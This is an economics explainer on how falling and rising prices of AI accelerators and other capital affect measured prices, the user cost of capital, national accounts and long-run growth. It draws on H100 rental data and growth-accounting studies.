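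Hardware prices have also risen in Germany, where US tariffs do not apply. In October 2026, laptops there cost 14.9 per cent more than a year earlier, desktop computers 13.1 per cent more and hard drives 40.8 per cent more, while overall inflation was 2.8 per cent. The figures come from the national statistics office, as reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *Drasztikus áremelkedés a hardverpiacon* (2026). Between 2020 and 2025, German desktop prices fell by 16.3 per cent.

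Tariffs may still have contributed to the rise in computer prices. Duties of up to 50 per cent on steel, aluminium and copper raise the cost of building and equipping a data centre. A tariff can also raise prices before it takes effect, if firms rush to import ahead of it. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) links a third-quarter surge in US imports of data-centre equipment to a 15 per cent duty on polysilicon products, due on 4 December. But the evidence from import prices and from Germany indicates that tariffs were a minor cause.

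### Cheaper performance and dearer computers

Epoch AI estimated that accelerator performance was becoming about a third cheaper each year. Much of the apparent conflict with the figures above comes from differences in the goods, periods and prices that each figure covers.

The consumer indexes cover household goods, so they leave out racks of accelerators. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its consumer price index for computers includes tablets, laptops, printers and smart speakers. The business index includes AI servers but averages them with office PCs, monitors and other equipment.

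Epoch AI's estimate also stops at the end of 2025, before the relative price of computers started rising, so the two records barely overlap for the period when they would differ most.

The price of performance can fall while a price index rises, even for the same chips in the same year. Suppose an old accelerator costs 30,000 dollars and does 100 units of work, and a new one costs 40,000 dollars and does 230. A shortage then raises both prices by 10 per cent, so a matched-model index also rises by 10 per cent. But a firm that switches from the old chip to the new one pays 191 dollars per unit of work instead of 300, a fall of 36 per cent.

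Luduvice and Pinheiro's accelerator index uses launch prices, which can also differ from what buyers pay. If the new chip launches at 40,000 dollars and scarcity later raises its price to 50,000, a series of launch prices still shows 174 dollars per unit of work, while buyers pay 217. An index based on launch prices tracks the technology more closely because it leaves out some of the effect of scarcity, but it overstates how much computing power firms got for their money. Rental rates, which the next section covers, are closer to what buyers pay.

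These differences do not explain everything. The business index rose by 1.6 per cent in 2025. Suppose accelerators made up a third of business spending on computers that year and became a third cheaper per unit of performance. The price of all other computers would then have had to rise by about 19 per cent, which is more than laptop or desktop prices in Germany rose even in the following year, at the height of the memory shortage. Accelerators may have had a smaller share, or peak performance may overstate the gain to users. If neither is true, the official index missed some of the improvement in AI servers, and computers were still becoming cheaper in 2025 while their official price was rising.

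### Permanent and temporary price changes

Fisher's 2006 paper *The dynamic effects of neutral and investment-specific technology shocks* separates technology from demand and bottlenecks by how long a price change lasts. Because shortages end when new factories open, while knowledge of a better way to make machines remains, Fisher assumed that only investment-specific technology can change the relative price of capital permanently.

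Researchers put the assumption to work in a vector autoregression (VAR), a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. Let $x_t$ be a list of variables in quarter $t$, with the relative price and labour productivity entered as growth rates:

$$x_t = A_1x_{t-1} + \dots + A_nx_{t-n} + u_t, \qquad u_t = B\varepsilon_t.$$

The vector $u_t$ holds the part of each variable that the equations failed to predict. Each of these surprises mixes several underlying shocks, $\varepsilon_t$, such as new technology or a change in interest rates. The data give $u_t$, but many different matrices $B$ could have produced it. To choose among them, a researcher adds up all the later effects of each shock, which gives the matrix

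$$C = (I - A_1 - \dots - A_n)^{-1}B.$$

For a variable entered as a growth rate, the matching row of $C$ gives each shock's permanent effect on the variable's level. Fisher's assumption sets every entry in the relative-price row to zero except the one for the investment-specific shock. In the labour-productivity row, only the investment-specific and neutral shocks may have nonzero entries. Other shocks can move the relative price and productivity for years, but their effects on both must eventually vanish.

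Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, apply this method to quarterly US data from 1993 to 2019. Their note for the Federal Reserve Board uses the growth of output, the relative price of capital, labour productivity and import prices, together with the current account, which is roughly exports minus imports plus net income from abroad. After an investment-specific shock of typical size (one standard deviation):

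- investment rises by about 2 per cent within a year;
- output gradually rises by about half a percentage point;
- import prices rise by about 1 percentage point within a year;
- the current account deficit widens by about 0.2 per cent of GDP for several quarters.

Fiori and colleagues put the last effect at roughly 10 per cent of the average deficit, which was 3 per cent of GDP, although an effect of 0.2 is closer to 7 per cent. They attribute about 60 per cent of the variation in the current account to these shocks. As a check, they find that a separate measure of productivity, adjusted for how hard firms use their workers and machines, rises by about half a point after the shock.

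Imports explain the link to the current account. By one estimate, US imports of high-tech equipment equal about 90 per cent of US investment in it, and most come from East Asia. When better equipment leads American firms to invest, much of the spending therefore goes abroad. Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico respond strongly to these US shocks. Canada responds much less, although it trades heavily with the United States. This is consistent with the shocks spreading through trade in technology goods.

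The finding on import prices is directly relevant to 2026 because it suggests that better technology can itself raise import prices, by setting off a surge in demand for equipment and its parts. But in the model, the import price is an average over all imports and the relative price of capital falls, whereas in 2026 the price of computers themselves rose.

Fiori and colleagues argue that the AI boom has the hallmarks of an investment-specific shock, citing heavy spending and a sustained fall in the price of AI hardware and computing equipment relative to consumption. But in their discussion of risks, they report that computer and semiconductor prices have begun to rise, and their note doesn't fully reconcile the two. Without the falling price, their case depends on investment and imports, and a surge in demand for imported computers would raise both, whatever caused the surge.

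### Using the method during a shortage

The sample ends in 2019, so the estimates show how earlier shocks played out but cannot be used to classify the present one. Adding 2026 data would not help, because the method depends on whether a price change lasts, which nobody can observe yet.

A VAR extrapolates from past patterns. Suppose that a surprise rise in the relative price was usually followed by a further rise 0.3 times as large in the next quarter, then 0.09 times, and so on. A surprise of 5 per cent today would then imply a permanent rise of 7.1 per cent (5/0.7). If the price were the only variable, the researcher would have to conclude that technology had got worse. Output, import prices and the current account help to separate a demand boom from a technology shock, but only to the extent that booms before 2019 resembled this one. A five-year shortage of memory chips would look nearly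 permanent in a 27-year sample.

Fisher's long-run assumption is useful here because it doesn't restrict prices in the first quarters after a shock. In the example of the 1.5-unit chip, the price of a unit of work rises from 1,000 dollars to 1,333, then falls to 667 once enough new factories open. The assumption is compatible with that whole path. AI could therefore be an investment-specific shock even though computer prices are rising, provided that they end up lower than they would have been without AI.

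The method would attribute some permanent price changes to technology even though they have other causes. If the three memory makers permanently raised their markups, the change would look like technical regress. So would a lasting tariff on computers, wherever the price index included it. The method may also overstate technical progress from 1993 to 2019, when electronics production moved to East Asia. Some of the fall in computer prices then came from cheaper labour abroad, and the method would count that part of the fall as better technology.

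For 2026, the direct evidence is more useful than the VAR. Engineers can measure how much work a new chip does, and manufacturers know how much labour, silicon and energy it takes to make one. Those measurements do not depend on how many buyers are waiting for the chip. The price will become informative again when new factories open, and it should then be compared with the price before the shortage. If a unit of computing costs less than it did in 2025, after adjusting for general inflation, the price record will show part of the technical progress made during the shortage.

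## What it costs to use capital for a year

A firm pays its workers by the hour, but a machine it buys lasts several years. To compare their costs, the firm needs to know what the machine costs per year. This is the rental price $R$ that the bakery company paid for its ovens in the opening section, also called the user cost of capital.

### Buy, use, resell

The cost is easiest to derive for a rental company that buys a machine, lets a customer use it for a year and then sells it. The company pays $P_t$ at the start. That money could have earned a return $r$ elsewhere, so by the end of the year the purchase has cost $P_t(1+r)$. Use wears out a fraction $\delta$ of the machine, and what remains does $1-\delta$ times the work of a new one. If a new machine with the original performance then costs $P_{t+1}$, the company can sell the used one for $(1-\delta)P_{t+1}$. To break even, it has to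 charge

$$R = P_t(1+r) - (1-\delta)P_{t+1}$$

at the end of the year. Competition stops it from charging more. A firm that owns its machines bears the same cost without receiving a bill, because it gives up the return on its money and its machines lose value.

In this example, an accelerator is priced at 1, the return is 8 per cent and physical wear is 5 per cent. If the price of the same performance stays at 1, the used chip is worth 0.95 at the end of the year, and a year's use costs 1.08 − 0.95, or 0.13. If that price falls by 27 per cent, the average yearly fall in Luduvice and Pinheiro's accelerator index, the used chip is worth 0.95 × 0.73, or 0.69. A year's use then costs 1.08 − 0.69, or 0.39, which is three times as much for the same purchase price.

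Writing $g$ for the expected fall in price as a fraction of today's price separates the parts of the cost:

$$R = P_t\,[\,r + \delta + (1-\delta)g\,].$$

The return contributes 0.08, wear 0.05 and the falling price 0.26. Most of the 0.39 is therefore the cost of buying now instead of in a year, when the same performance will be cheaper.

| Price today | Expected price change over the year | Cost of a year's use |
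|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.13 |
| 1 | −27% | 0.39 |
| 0.73 | −27% | 0.28 |
| 0.73 | None | 0.09 |

Capital costs less to use for a year after its price has fallen, but more if buyers expect the price to keep falling. If the price falls by 27 per cent every year, the cost of use starts at 0.39 and falls at the same rate, so it does not drop below 0.13, its level when the price is constant, until the fifth year. If the decline stops after one year and nobody expects it to resume, the cost drops at once from 0.39 to 0.09.

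Since $P_{t+1}$ is a future price, a buyer has to forecast it to calculate the cost of use. A buyer who expects the price to fall by 10 per cent calculates a cost of 0.23, and one who expects a 40 per cent fall calculates 0.51. If $P_t$ and $P_{t+1}$ are dollar prices, $r$ has to be a dollar return, and if they are prices relative to consumer goods, $r$ has to be a return after inflation. The formula also leaves out taxes, which can raise or lower the cost.

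### Wear and obsolescence

The accelerator in the example loses 31 per cent of its value in a year, although it does only 5 per cent less work. The rest of the loss is obsolescence, because a buyer can get the same work from a new chip for less money.

Obsolescence can enter the formula through the depreciation rate or through the price, but must be counted only once. Suppose each year's new accelerator costs the same as last year's but does 37 per cent more work. The price of a given amount of computing work then falls by 27 per cent a year. An economist who estimates depreciation from second-hand prices finds a rate of 31 per cent, which already includes obsolescence, so the formula should use the unchanged price of a new chip.

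| Depreciation rate used | Price change used | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (wear only) | −27% (constant performance) | 0.39 |
| 31% (wear and obsolescence) | None (price per new chip) | 0.39 |
| 31% (wear and obsolescence) | −27% (constant performance) | 0.57 |
| 5% (wear only) | None (price per new chip) | 0.13 |

Either of the first two combinations is correct. The third counts obsolescence twice, which overstates the cost by almost half, and the last omits obsolescence.

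Measuring the capital stock requires the same care. If an economist has already converted spending into units of constant performance, the stock should shrink only when machines wear out or firms scrap them. Luduvice and Pinheiro depreciate their stock of AI capital by 15.6 per cent a year. If that rate includes obsolescence, their stock is too small.

These mistakes are easy to make. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a draft paper on measuring AI in the national accounts, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) add the required return and depreciation, then subtract the rate at which AI capital becomes cheaper. They should add that rate, as a fuller formula in one of their footnotes implies. With the figures from the example, their version gives a user cost of −0.14, which would mean the owner pays customers to use the chip. They also call their depreciation rate "economic", a term that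 normally covers obsolescence, and multiply it by a quality-adjusted price. Putting a rate taken from second-hand prices into their formula would therefore count obsolescence twice.

### Choosing when to scrap a machine

A fixed depreciation rate hides a decision, because many machines still work when their owners replace them. Cooley, Greenwood and Yorukoglu (1997), in *The replacement problem*, built a model in which owners choose the date. The economy has a fixed number of plants, and each plant's capital keeps its full performance until the owner replaces it or it reaches a maximum age. New capital goods improve every year. Leaving taxes aside, an owner replaces capital of age $i$ when

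$$V_1 - qk > V_i.$$

Here $V_1$ is the present value of the profits from a newly equipped plant, $qk$ is the cost of the new capital, and $V_i$ is the value of keeping the old capital for another year.

Wages rise as the rest of the economy grows, so a plant whose equipment has not improved becomes less profitable even if nothing in it wears out. In the model, labour receives 65 per cent of income and wages grow by 1.24 per cent a year, so an unchanged plant's profit shrinks by about 2.3 per cent a year. After 34 years, it earns 46 per cent of what it earned when new and 30 per cent of what a newly equipped plant earns by then.

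Taxes also affect when owners retire their capital. When the tax on capital income is between 25 and 28 per cent, owners in the model replace their capital after 34 years. At somewhat higher rates, some or all of them keep it for a 35th year. Cooley and colleagues compared the US tax rules of 1960 with the more generous rules of 1985. The model predicts that the average age of capital would fall from 13.6 to 11.8 years, and the actual figure fell from 13.9 to 11.4. The level in 1985 is a weak test of the model, because they had chosen its parameters to match the average age in 1989. The predicted change is a better test, though part of the actual change came from firms modernising after the Second World War.

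Owners scrap capital that still works only if it takes up something scarce. Cooley and colleagues prove that under constant returns to scale nobody replaces capital before it reaches its maximum age. In that case new capital earns just enough to cover its price, so replacing an old machine would forfeit whatever the old one still earns.

When power is scarce, a data centre may replace an old chip that still makes money. Suppose that, after running costs, an old chip earns 2 dollars an hour and a new one earns 5 dollars, and that owning the new one costs 3.50 an hour. If there is power for both, the owner runs both and keeps the old chip as long as it earns anything after running costs. If there is power for only one, the owner keeps the old chip until its earnings fall below 1.50 an hour, which is what the new chip would earn after the cost of owning it.

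### Renting an H100

Nvidia's H100 chip is a test case because many companies rent it out by the hour. The newer Blackwell chips do about twice as much work per dollar, so the H100 should have become cheaper to rent as Blackwell spread. The longest record of H100 rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which the firm checks against transactions. The firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second measure, which combines the survey results with prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces.

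| Dollars per hour for one H100 | One-year contract, middle of surveyed range | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | – |

The formula implies that if buyers expect the price of performance to fall steadily, rents fall at the same rate. Until October 2025 the contract rate fell by about 24 per cent a year, close to the 27 per cent fall in the accelerator index. The match is rough because the hourly rate also covers electricity, buildings and staff.

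Then the rate rose by 38 per cent in five months, and by April it was 41 per cent above its October level. SemiAnalysis reports that most of the industry had expected it to fall. Better chips limit the rent of older ones only if customers can get the better ones. If a Blackwell chip does three times the work of an H100 and rents for 4 dollars an hour, a customer who can get either will pay at most 1.33 dollars an hour for the H100. In the shortage of early 2026 most customers had no such choice, because others had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

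The user cost formula still holds in a shortage, but the rent now determines the price of the chip:

$$P_t = \frac{R + (1-\delta)P_{t+1}}{1+r}.$$

Suppose the rent in the earlier example rises by 40 per cent for one year, from 0.39 to 0.54, and everyone still expects the used chip to be worth 0.69 at the end. Buyers would then pay 1.14 for the chip today instead of 1. An economist who calculates the rent from the list price and the usual 27 per cent decline would still get 0.39.

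Higher rents also keep equipment in use longer. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed contracts for H100 chips at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and that some renewals run into 2028. A few months before, financial analysts had criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of such chips over six years.

The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it has a stake in the market it measures. Its own composite index hardly moved during the same months. That index gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, and sellers of short-term computing tend to leave their posted prices unchanged and let capacity sell out. SemiAnalysis lists H100s without a contract as sold out from February to April 2026, so customers could not necessarily rent a chip at the posted price in those months. TrendForce's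 *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites industry sources in China who put the rise since October at 20 to 30 per cent.

Later figures are harder to compare. By the middle of 2026, SemiAnalysis (2026) knew of only a few specialist providers still offering one-year rentals, and some of them wanted the whole year's rent in advance. At a return of 8 per cent, paying in advance adds about 4 per cent to the cost without changing the quoted rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of transactions with specialist providers stood at 2.74 dollars an hour and the median advertised rate at 3.53, but neither figure continues the one-year series. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden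 surplus, so part of the rise may already have reversed.

### Capital that arrives as a service

Most firms that use AI own no accelerators. They pay a cloud provider, which owns the computers and sells their use over the internet, or they pay an AI company for its model's answers. Bontadini and colleagues explain why this makes AI capital's share of income and its rental price hard to find in the national accounts.

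The shares of a firm's value added that go to capital and labour depend on who owns the machines. Suppose an insurer produces 600 dollars of value added, of which 400 goes to wages and 60 covers the yearly cost of its own AI servers. AI capital then receives 10 per cent of the insurer's value added, and labour 67 per cent. If the insurer sells the servers to a cloud provider and rents the same computing for 60 dollars, national accountants subtract the fee as a purchased input, like a bakery's flour. The insurer's value added falls to 540 dollars, its AI capital share falls to zero, and its labour share rises to 74 per cent, although its staff and computers do the same work as before.

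The missing 60 dollars appears in the cloud provider's income, so economy-wide totals do not change. Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI capital seems to be concentrated in the technology industry even when other industries use it heavily. The accounts correctly record capital under its owner but do not show who uses it. If the provider has market power, part of its income is pure profit, which a researcher could mistake for a return on capital.

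The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules, the System of National Accounts, covers part of the gap. A firm with a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware now counts as investing in it if the firm bears the risk of operating it. Pay-per-use computing and model subscriptions remain purchased inputs. Bontadini and colleagues argue that statisticians should count cloud services as investment when a firm buys them to build something durable, such as a model trained on its own records. Existing rules allow this in principle.

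The rental price is missing because a cloud bill records only spending, and no official price index separates the price of AI services from the quantity used. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from what AI companies charge per token, a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of a word. They collected launch prices for 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026 and fitted a trend to 19 of them. The price per token fell by 24.5 per cent a year. It fell by 38.5 per cent a year when they divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted figure is wide, from 14 to 56 per cent.

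The quality adjustment is less reliable than the price data. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Dividing the price by the score treats a GPT-5 token as worth 15 per cent more. If the scale gave the two models 30 and 50 points for the same test results, a GPT-5 token would count as worth 67 per cent more. The index can rank models, but its scores don't measure how much work a token does. The price per token also doesn't measure what a task costs, since some models write many more tokens than others to answer the same question.

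Bontadini and colleagues use this index as a stand-in for the purchase price of AI capital, arguing that competition makes rental and purchase prices fall together. That requires the return, depreciation and expected fall in price to be steady, but rents can change direction abruptly, as the H100 contract rate shows. Token prices also differ from the rent on chips. If a chip's rent rises by 40 per cent while better software lets it produce four times as many tokens, the rental cost per token falls by 65 per cent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and accelerator rents did move in opposite directions in 2026. A token price is closer to the rental price of chips, software and trained model together, while an accelerator's hourly rate is closer to the rental price of the hardware alone.

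Bontadini and colleagues also tried to correct the income share. In US data from 1987 to 2024, the share of income going to computers, software and related research rose sharply in the industries that produce software and only modestly in other industries. Counting the other industries' cloud payments as part of their capital income narrowed the gap appreciably. The corrected figures are only a rough measure of how much AI capital other industries use, because the researchers could not separate AI from ordinary cloud computing and part of any cloud fee pays for the provider's electricity and staff.

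## How much growth comes from cheaper capital

A firm that can get machines more cheaply uses more of them. When machines become cheaper for every firm, output per worker rises across the economy, and part of the extra output pays for still more machines.

In Greenwood and colleagues' production function, equipment has an exponent of 0.17 and structures one of 0.13. Suppose people always invest the same shares of output, and $q$ rises by 1 per cent. Once firms have replaced their old machines, they have 1 per cent more equipment, and output is 0.17 per cent higher. People invest part of the extra output, which raises the stocks of both equipment and structures by 0.17 per cent. The two exponents add up to 0.30, so output rises by another 0.05 per cent. The next round adds 0.015 per cent, and all the rounds together come to

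$$0.17\,(1 + 0.30 + 0.30^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.17}{0.70} = 0.24 \text{ per cent}.$$

If $q$ rises by 1 per cent every year, output per hour eventually grows by 0.24 per cent a year, even if nothing else improves. A higher saving rate could not sustain this growth, because each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, and replacing worn-out machines eventually uses up the extra saving. When machines keep getting cheaper, equipment can grow faster than output even if people don't save a larger share of their income.

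### The balanced-growth formula

Economists calculate the long-run effect on a balanced growth path, where output, consumption and both kinds of investment spending, all measured in consumption goods, grow at the same rate. Let $g$ be that rate per hour of work. The stock of structures per hour also grows at $g$. The stock of equipment per hour grows at $g + g_q$, because each unit of spending buys more equipment every year. With the Cobb-Douglas function, growth in output per hour is then

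$$g = g_z + \alpha_e(g + g_q) + \alpha_s g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{g_z + \alpha_e g_q}{1-\alpha_e-\alpha_s},$$

where $\alpha_e$ and $\alpha_s$ are the exponents of equipment and structures. Investment-specific progress therefore adds $\alpha_e/(1-\alpha_e-\alpha_s)$ times its own growth rate. With most other production functions, a balanced path exists only under special conditions.

For the United States between 1954 and 1990, Greenwood and colleagues put the growth of $q$ at 3.21 per cent a year and neutral progress at 0.39 per cent. Investment-specific progress adds 0.17 × 3.21/0.70, or 0.78 points a year, to the growth of output per hour, and neutral progress adds 0.39/0.70, or 0.56. Output per hour therefore grows by 1.34 per cent a year, with 58 per cent of that growth coming from investment-specific progress. Over the 36 years, output per hour rises by about 61 per cent,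 whereas neutral progress alone would have raised it by about 22 per cent.

Greenwood and Jovanovic used the same formula with $q$ growing by 4 per cent a year and got 63 per cent. They calculated $z$ as a residual, by dividing output by what the measured inputs should have produced. Neutral progress therefore includes the effects of unmeasured factors, such as better schooling, and of any error in the price of equipment. Since total growth is known, overstating the growth of $q$ by one percentage point moves 0.24 percentage points of growth from neutral to investment-specific progress.

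### Which prices, and which years

The 58 per cent rests on Gordon's equipment prices, which fall much faster than the official ones. Moura (2021), in *Trend breaks and the long-run implications of investment-specific technological progress*, kept the formula and the exponents but used official prices, and he measured output per person aged 16 and over instead of per hour. A statistical test found that the growth rates of both kinds of progress changed around the end of 1977, so he also calculated the two periods separately:

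| Period | Growth of output per person, per year | From neutral progress | From investment-specific progress | Investment-specific share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2019 | 1.58% | 1.07 points | 0.51 points | 32% |
| 1950–1977 | 2.40% | 2.30 points | 0.10 points | 4% |
| 1978–2019 | 1.03% | 0.25 points | 0.78 points | 76% |

The share of growth from investment-specific progress rose from 4 to 76 per cent mainly because neutral progress almost stopped. If neutral progress had continued to add 2.30 points a year after 1977, the 0.78 points from investment-specific progress would have been 25 per cent of growth. Growth was slow after 1977, and investment-specific progress added no more per year than Greenwood and colleagues had found for 1954 to 1990.

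The 4 per cent figure is doubtful too. Gordon's index rose 2.9 percentage points a year more slowly than the official index of his day. If the same error affects Moura's figures for 1950 to 1977, $q$ grew by about 3.3 per cent a year instead of 0.4, and investment-specific progress accounts for a third of growth in that period.

### What counts as output

The other dispute is over what the percentage should measure. Standard growth accounting starts from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Greenwood and colleagues prefer to measure output in consumption goods. By that measure, a single 1 per cent rise in $q$ leaves output unchanged at first and later raises it by 0.24 per cent, and they credit the whole increase to $q$.

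A growth accountant, like BEA, values new equipment at constant quality. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, firms spend 7.3 per cent of output on equipment. Output therefore rises by 0.073 per cent at once, without any extra inputs, and the accountant records this as productivity growth. When the larger stock of equipment raises output in later years, she records it as a contribution of capital, with no credit to technology. Productivity growth is then

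$$\mu = g_z + s_e g_q,$$

where $s_e$ is equipment's share of spending. That share is smaller than equipment's share of income, 0.17, because the income from equipment has to cover taxes and a return to the owner as well as new purchases.

Oulton compared Greenwood and colleagues' data with a growth-accounting study by Jorgenson and Stiroh, which used official prices and covered 1958 to 1996. The percentages below are his, except those in the second row, which follow from his figures:

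| What the percentage measures | Greenwood and colleagues' data | Jorgenson and Stiroh's data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long-run growth in output per hour due to $q$, output in consumption goods | 58% | 37% |
| The same, with equipment valued at constant quality | 65% | 45% |
| Share of productivity growth due to $q$ | 38% | 26% |
| Share of productivity growth that comes from equipment makers | 42% | 33% |

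Including the quality of investment in output raises the percentage. The figures in the last two rows are lower because they leave out the extra capital that progress brings about. This omission reduces the contribution of $q$ more than that of neutral progress, because $q$ works mainly through capital accumulation. Hulten's *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital* gives an upper figure of 20 per cent for US manufacturing, which measures something similar to the figure in the third row.

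Oulton attributes the gap between the two studies' main results, 58 and 33 per cent, more to data than to method. But the table shows that both matter, and that which matters more depends on which is changed first. Switching to official prices first lowers 58 to 37, and changing the method then takes off another 4 points. If the method is changed first, 58 falls to 42, and the data account for the remaining 9 points.

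Greenwood and Krusell (2007), in *Growth accounting with investment-specific technological progress*, replied that the choice between the two approaches matters because they give very different estimates. The first row is suited to asking how much slower living standards would have risen if equipment had never become cheaper, since people would have lost the consumption that the extra machines made possible. Oulton accepts that this benchmark has theoretical support. He objects that a welfare measure should subtract depreciation, but this does not affect the percentage, because net and gross output grow at the same rate on a balanced path. Growth accounting is better for finding which industries productivity growth comes from.

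### Dearer buildings

Greenwood and colleagues hold the relative price of structures constant, but buildings have become much more expensive. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, let both prices change. Each year between 1970 and 2020, US equipment became about 2.9 per cent cheaper relative to the general price level, and structures became 1 per cent more expensive. The balanced-growth formula therefore includes another term, the growth rate of $q$ for structures, which is −1 per cent. With Choi and Lee's exponents of 0.147 for equipment and 0.231 for structures, cheaper equipment adds 0.69 percentage points to annual growth and more expensive structures subtract 0.38.

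Their model also has a research sector, which produces the ideas that raise productivity. Researchers need equipment and buildings too, so the price of capital affects how many ideas they produce.

| Effect on US growth in output per person | Through more or less capital in production | Through research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper equipment | +0.69 | +0.64 | +1.32 |
| Dearer structures | −0.38 | −0.12 | −0.50 |
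| Population growth (more researchers) | – | +0.64 | +0.64 |
| Total | | | +1.46 |

Actual growth was 1.69 per cent a year. Half of the 0.12-point loss through research occurs because laboratories and offices cost more, and half because more expensive buildings reduce output, which leaves less to spend on research.

The research column is the least certain part of the table because it depends on how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Choi and Lee assume that past discoveries make new ones much harder to find. Under a more neutral assumption, cheaper equipment would add 4 percentage points a year and total growth would be 6.4 per cent, which is far too high. Under a more pessimistic one, equipment would add 1.04 points and total growth would be only 0.9 per cent. Across this range, more expensive structures cancel 26 to 43 per cent of the gain from equipment, so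 this share is more reliable than the estimate of either effect.

The loss in production also depends on the weight on structures. Choi and Lee's exponent covers housing. Homes, home improvements and brokers' commissions made up about 60 per cent of investment in structures in 2020. With Greenwood and colleagues' exponent of 0.13, the loss would be 0.19 points instead of 0.38.

Between 1996 and 2020, US construction prices rose relative to prices in general, and Choi and Lee attribute 47 per cent of that rise to falling construction productivity. They split each price rise into the part due to higher input prices and the part due to lower productivity. In most industries, productivity growth offsets the effect of rising wages on prices, but in construction, productivity fell and pushed prices up further. Across thirteen rich economies, falling construction productivity accounts for 59 per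 cent of the rise on average.

Some of the rise in the price of structures may be measurement error, since new buildings may have improved in ways the price indexes miss. Choi and Lee cite an upper estimate of half a point a year for this error, which would halve the loss of growth to 0.25 points. Letting firms replace buildings with less-skilled labour, instead of fixing the exponents of the production function, reduces the loss to about 0.4 points. In the model, US growth would have been 0.35 points higher if the price of structures had risen by only 0.4 per cent a year, as was typical in high-income countries.

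### Why the gains can come late

In Moura's figures, neutral progress nearly stopped just as equipment began to get cheaper more quickly. Greenwood and Jovanovic point out that correcting the capital stock for quality makes this more puzzling. With the correction, firms had even more capital after 1973 than the usual figures show, yet they produced little extra output.

Hornstein and Krusell argue in *Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* (1996) that faster progress in equipment may have caused part of the productivity slowdown, because workers need time to learn how to use new machines. Suppose a firm has ten machines and replaces one every year, and each new machine reaches 60 per cent of its potential in its first year, 80 per cent in its second and all of it from then on. On average, the firm's machines reach 94 per cent of their potential. If better machines lead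 it to replace two a year, the average falls to 88 per cent. Productivity falls at first unless the new machines are better by enough to offset this loss.

Greenwood and Jovanovic collected evidence that such learning is slow. One study of 2,000 firms found that learning raises a plant's productivity by 15 per cent over its first fourteen years. At Lawrence No. 2, an American cotton mill, output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year between 1836 and 1856 although the owners installed no new equipment.

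They also simulated an economy in which growth in $q$ rises from 3.5 to 5 per cent a year, firms adopt the new technology gradually, and each plant needs about fifteen years to master it. Output per hour took about thirty years to overtake the path it would have followed without the new technology, or about twenty when they removed the learning. These results depend on assumptions about how fast firms adopt and learn, but they show that the balanced-growth formula can be a poor guide for decades.

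Hornstein and Krusell's other explanation is that statisticians miss much of what new equipment produces. A bank that installs computers may offer customers faster and more convenient service. But statisticians have estimated the real output of some services from the number of employees, so measured output per worker in those services cannot rise. By the early 1990s, industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, trade and other services, produced more than half of US GDP. This error lasts as long as progress in equipment stays fast, whereas the effect of learning fades.

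Hornstein and Krusell call their results suggestive, because the size of both effects depends on numbers nobody knows well. If they are right, Moura's 76 per cent includes the full long-run gain from cheaper equipment, while the losses from adopting it are attributed to weak neutral progress. The net contribution of cheaper equipment in the first decades after 1977 would be smaller than that.

Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis), reports that three measures of US productivity showed no boom up to early 2026. An investment that pays off slowly and one that never pays off would both look like this in their first years.

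### If computing stops getting cheaper

A pause in the fall of equipment prices slows growth only gradually. If all equipment stopped getting cheaper relative to consumer goods, Greenwood and colleagues' figures imply that long-run growth in output per hour would fall from 1.34 to 0.56 per cent a year. But firms would still be replacing old machines they had bought when a unit of performance cost more, so the stock of equipment would keep growing quickly for a while. If 12.4 per cent of equipment wears out each year, growth is still about 1.2 per cent in the third year of the pause and takes about seven years to fall halfway to its new long-run rate. After three years, output per hour is only about 0.3 per cent lower than it would have been. If prices then fall to where they would have been without the pause, the long-run path of output per hour does not change.

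Computers began to get dearer relative to consumer goods only in early 2026, so a pause of this kind has barely started.

In growth accounting, a pause in the decline of equipment prices lowers productivity growth at once, because the method counts equipment when firms buy it. On Greenwood and colleagues' data, productivity growth would drop from 0.62 to 0.39 per cent. If scarcity caused the pause while chips were still improving, an economist who infers $q$ from prices would miss that progress. But it would still show up if the economist measured the chip industry's productivity from its output and inputs, with an accurate price index. Much of that progress would not appear in US productivity, because factories abroad make many of the chips.

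In Choi and Lee's table of US prices, the relative price of equipment fell by 70 per cent between 1970 and 2020. The price of computers fell by more than 99 per cent and that of communication equipment by 94 per cent, while general industrial machinery became 6 per cent more expensive. Weighted by 2020 spending shares, computers account for at least two fifths of the fall in equipment prices and communication equipment for another quarter.

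If computers alone stopped getting cheaper, the gain from equipment in Choi and Lee's model would fall from 1.32 percentage points to 0.8 or less. If communication equipment also stopped getting cheaper, the gain would be about 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 points lost because buildings are getting more expensive. Changes in the price of capital would then slow US growth slightly.
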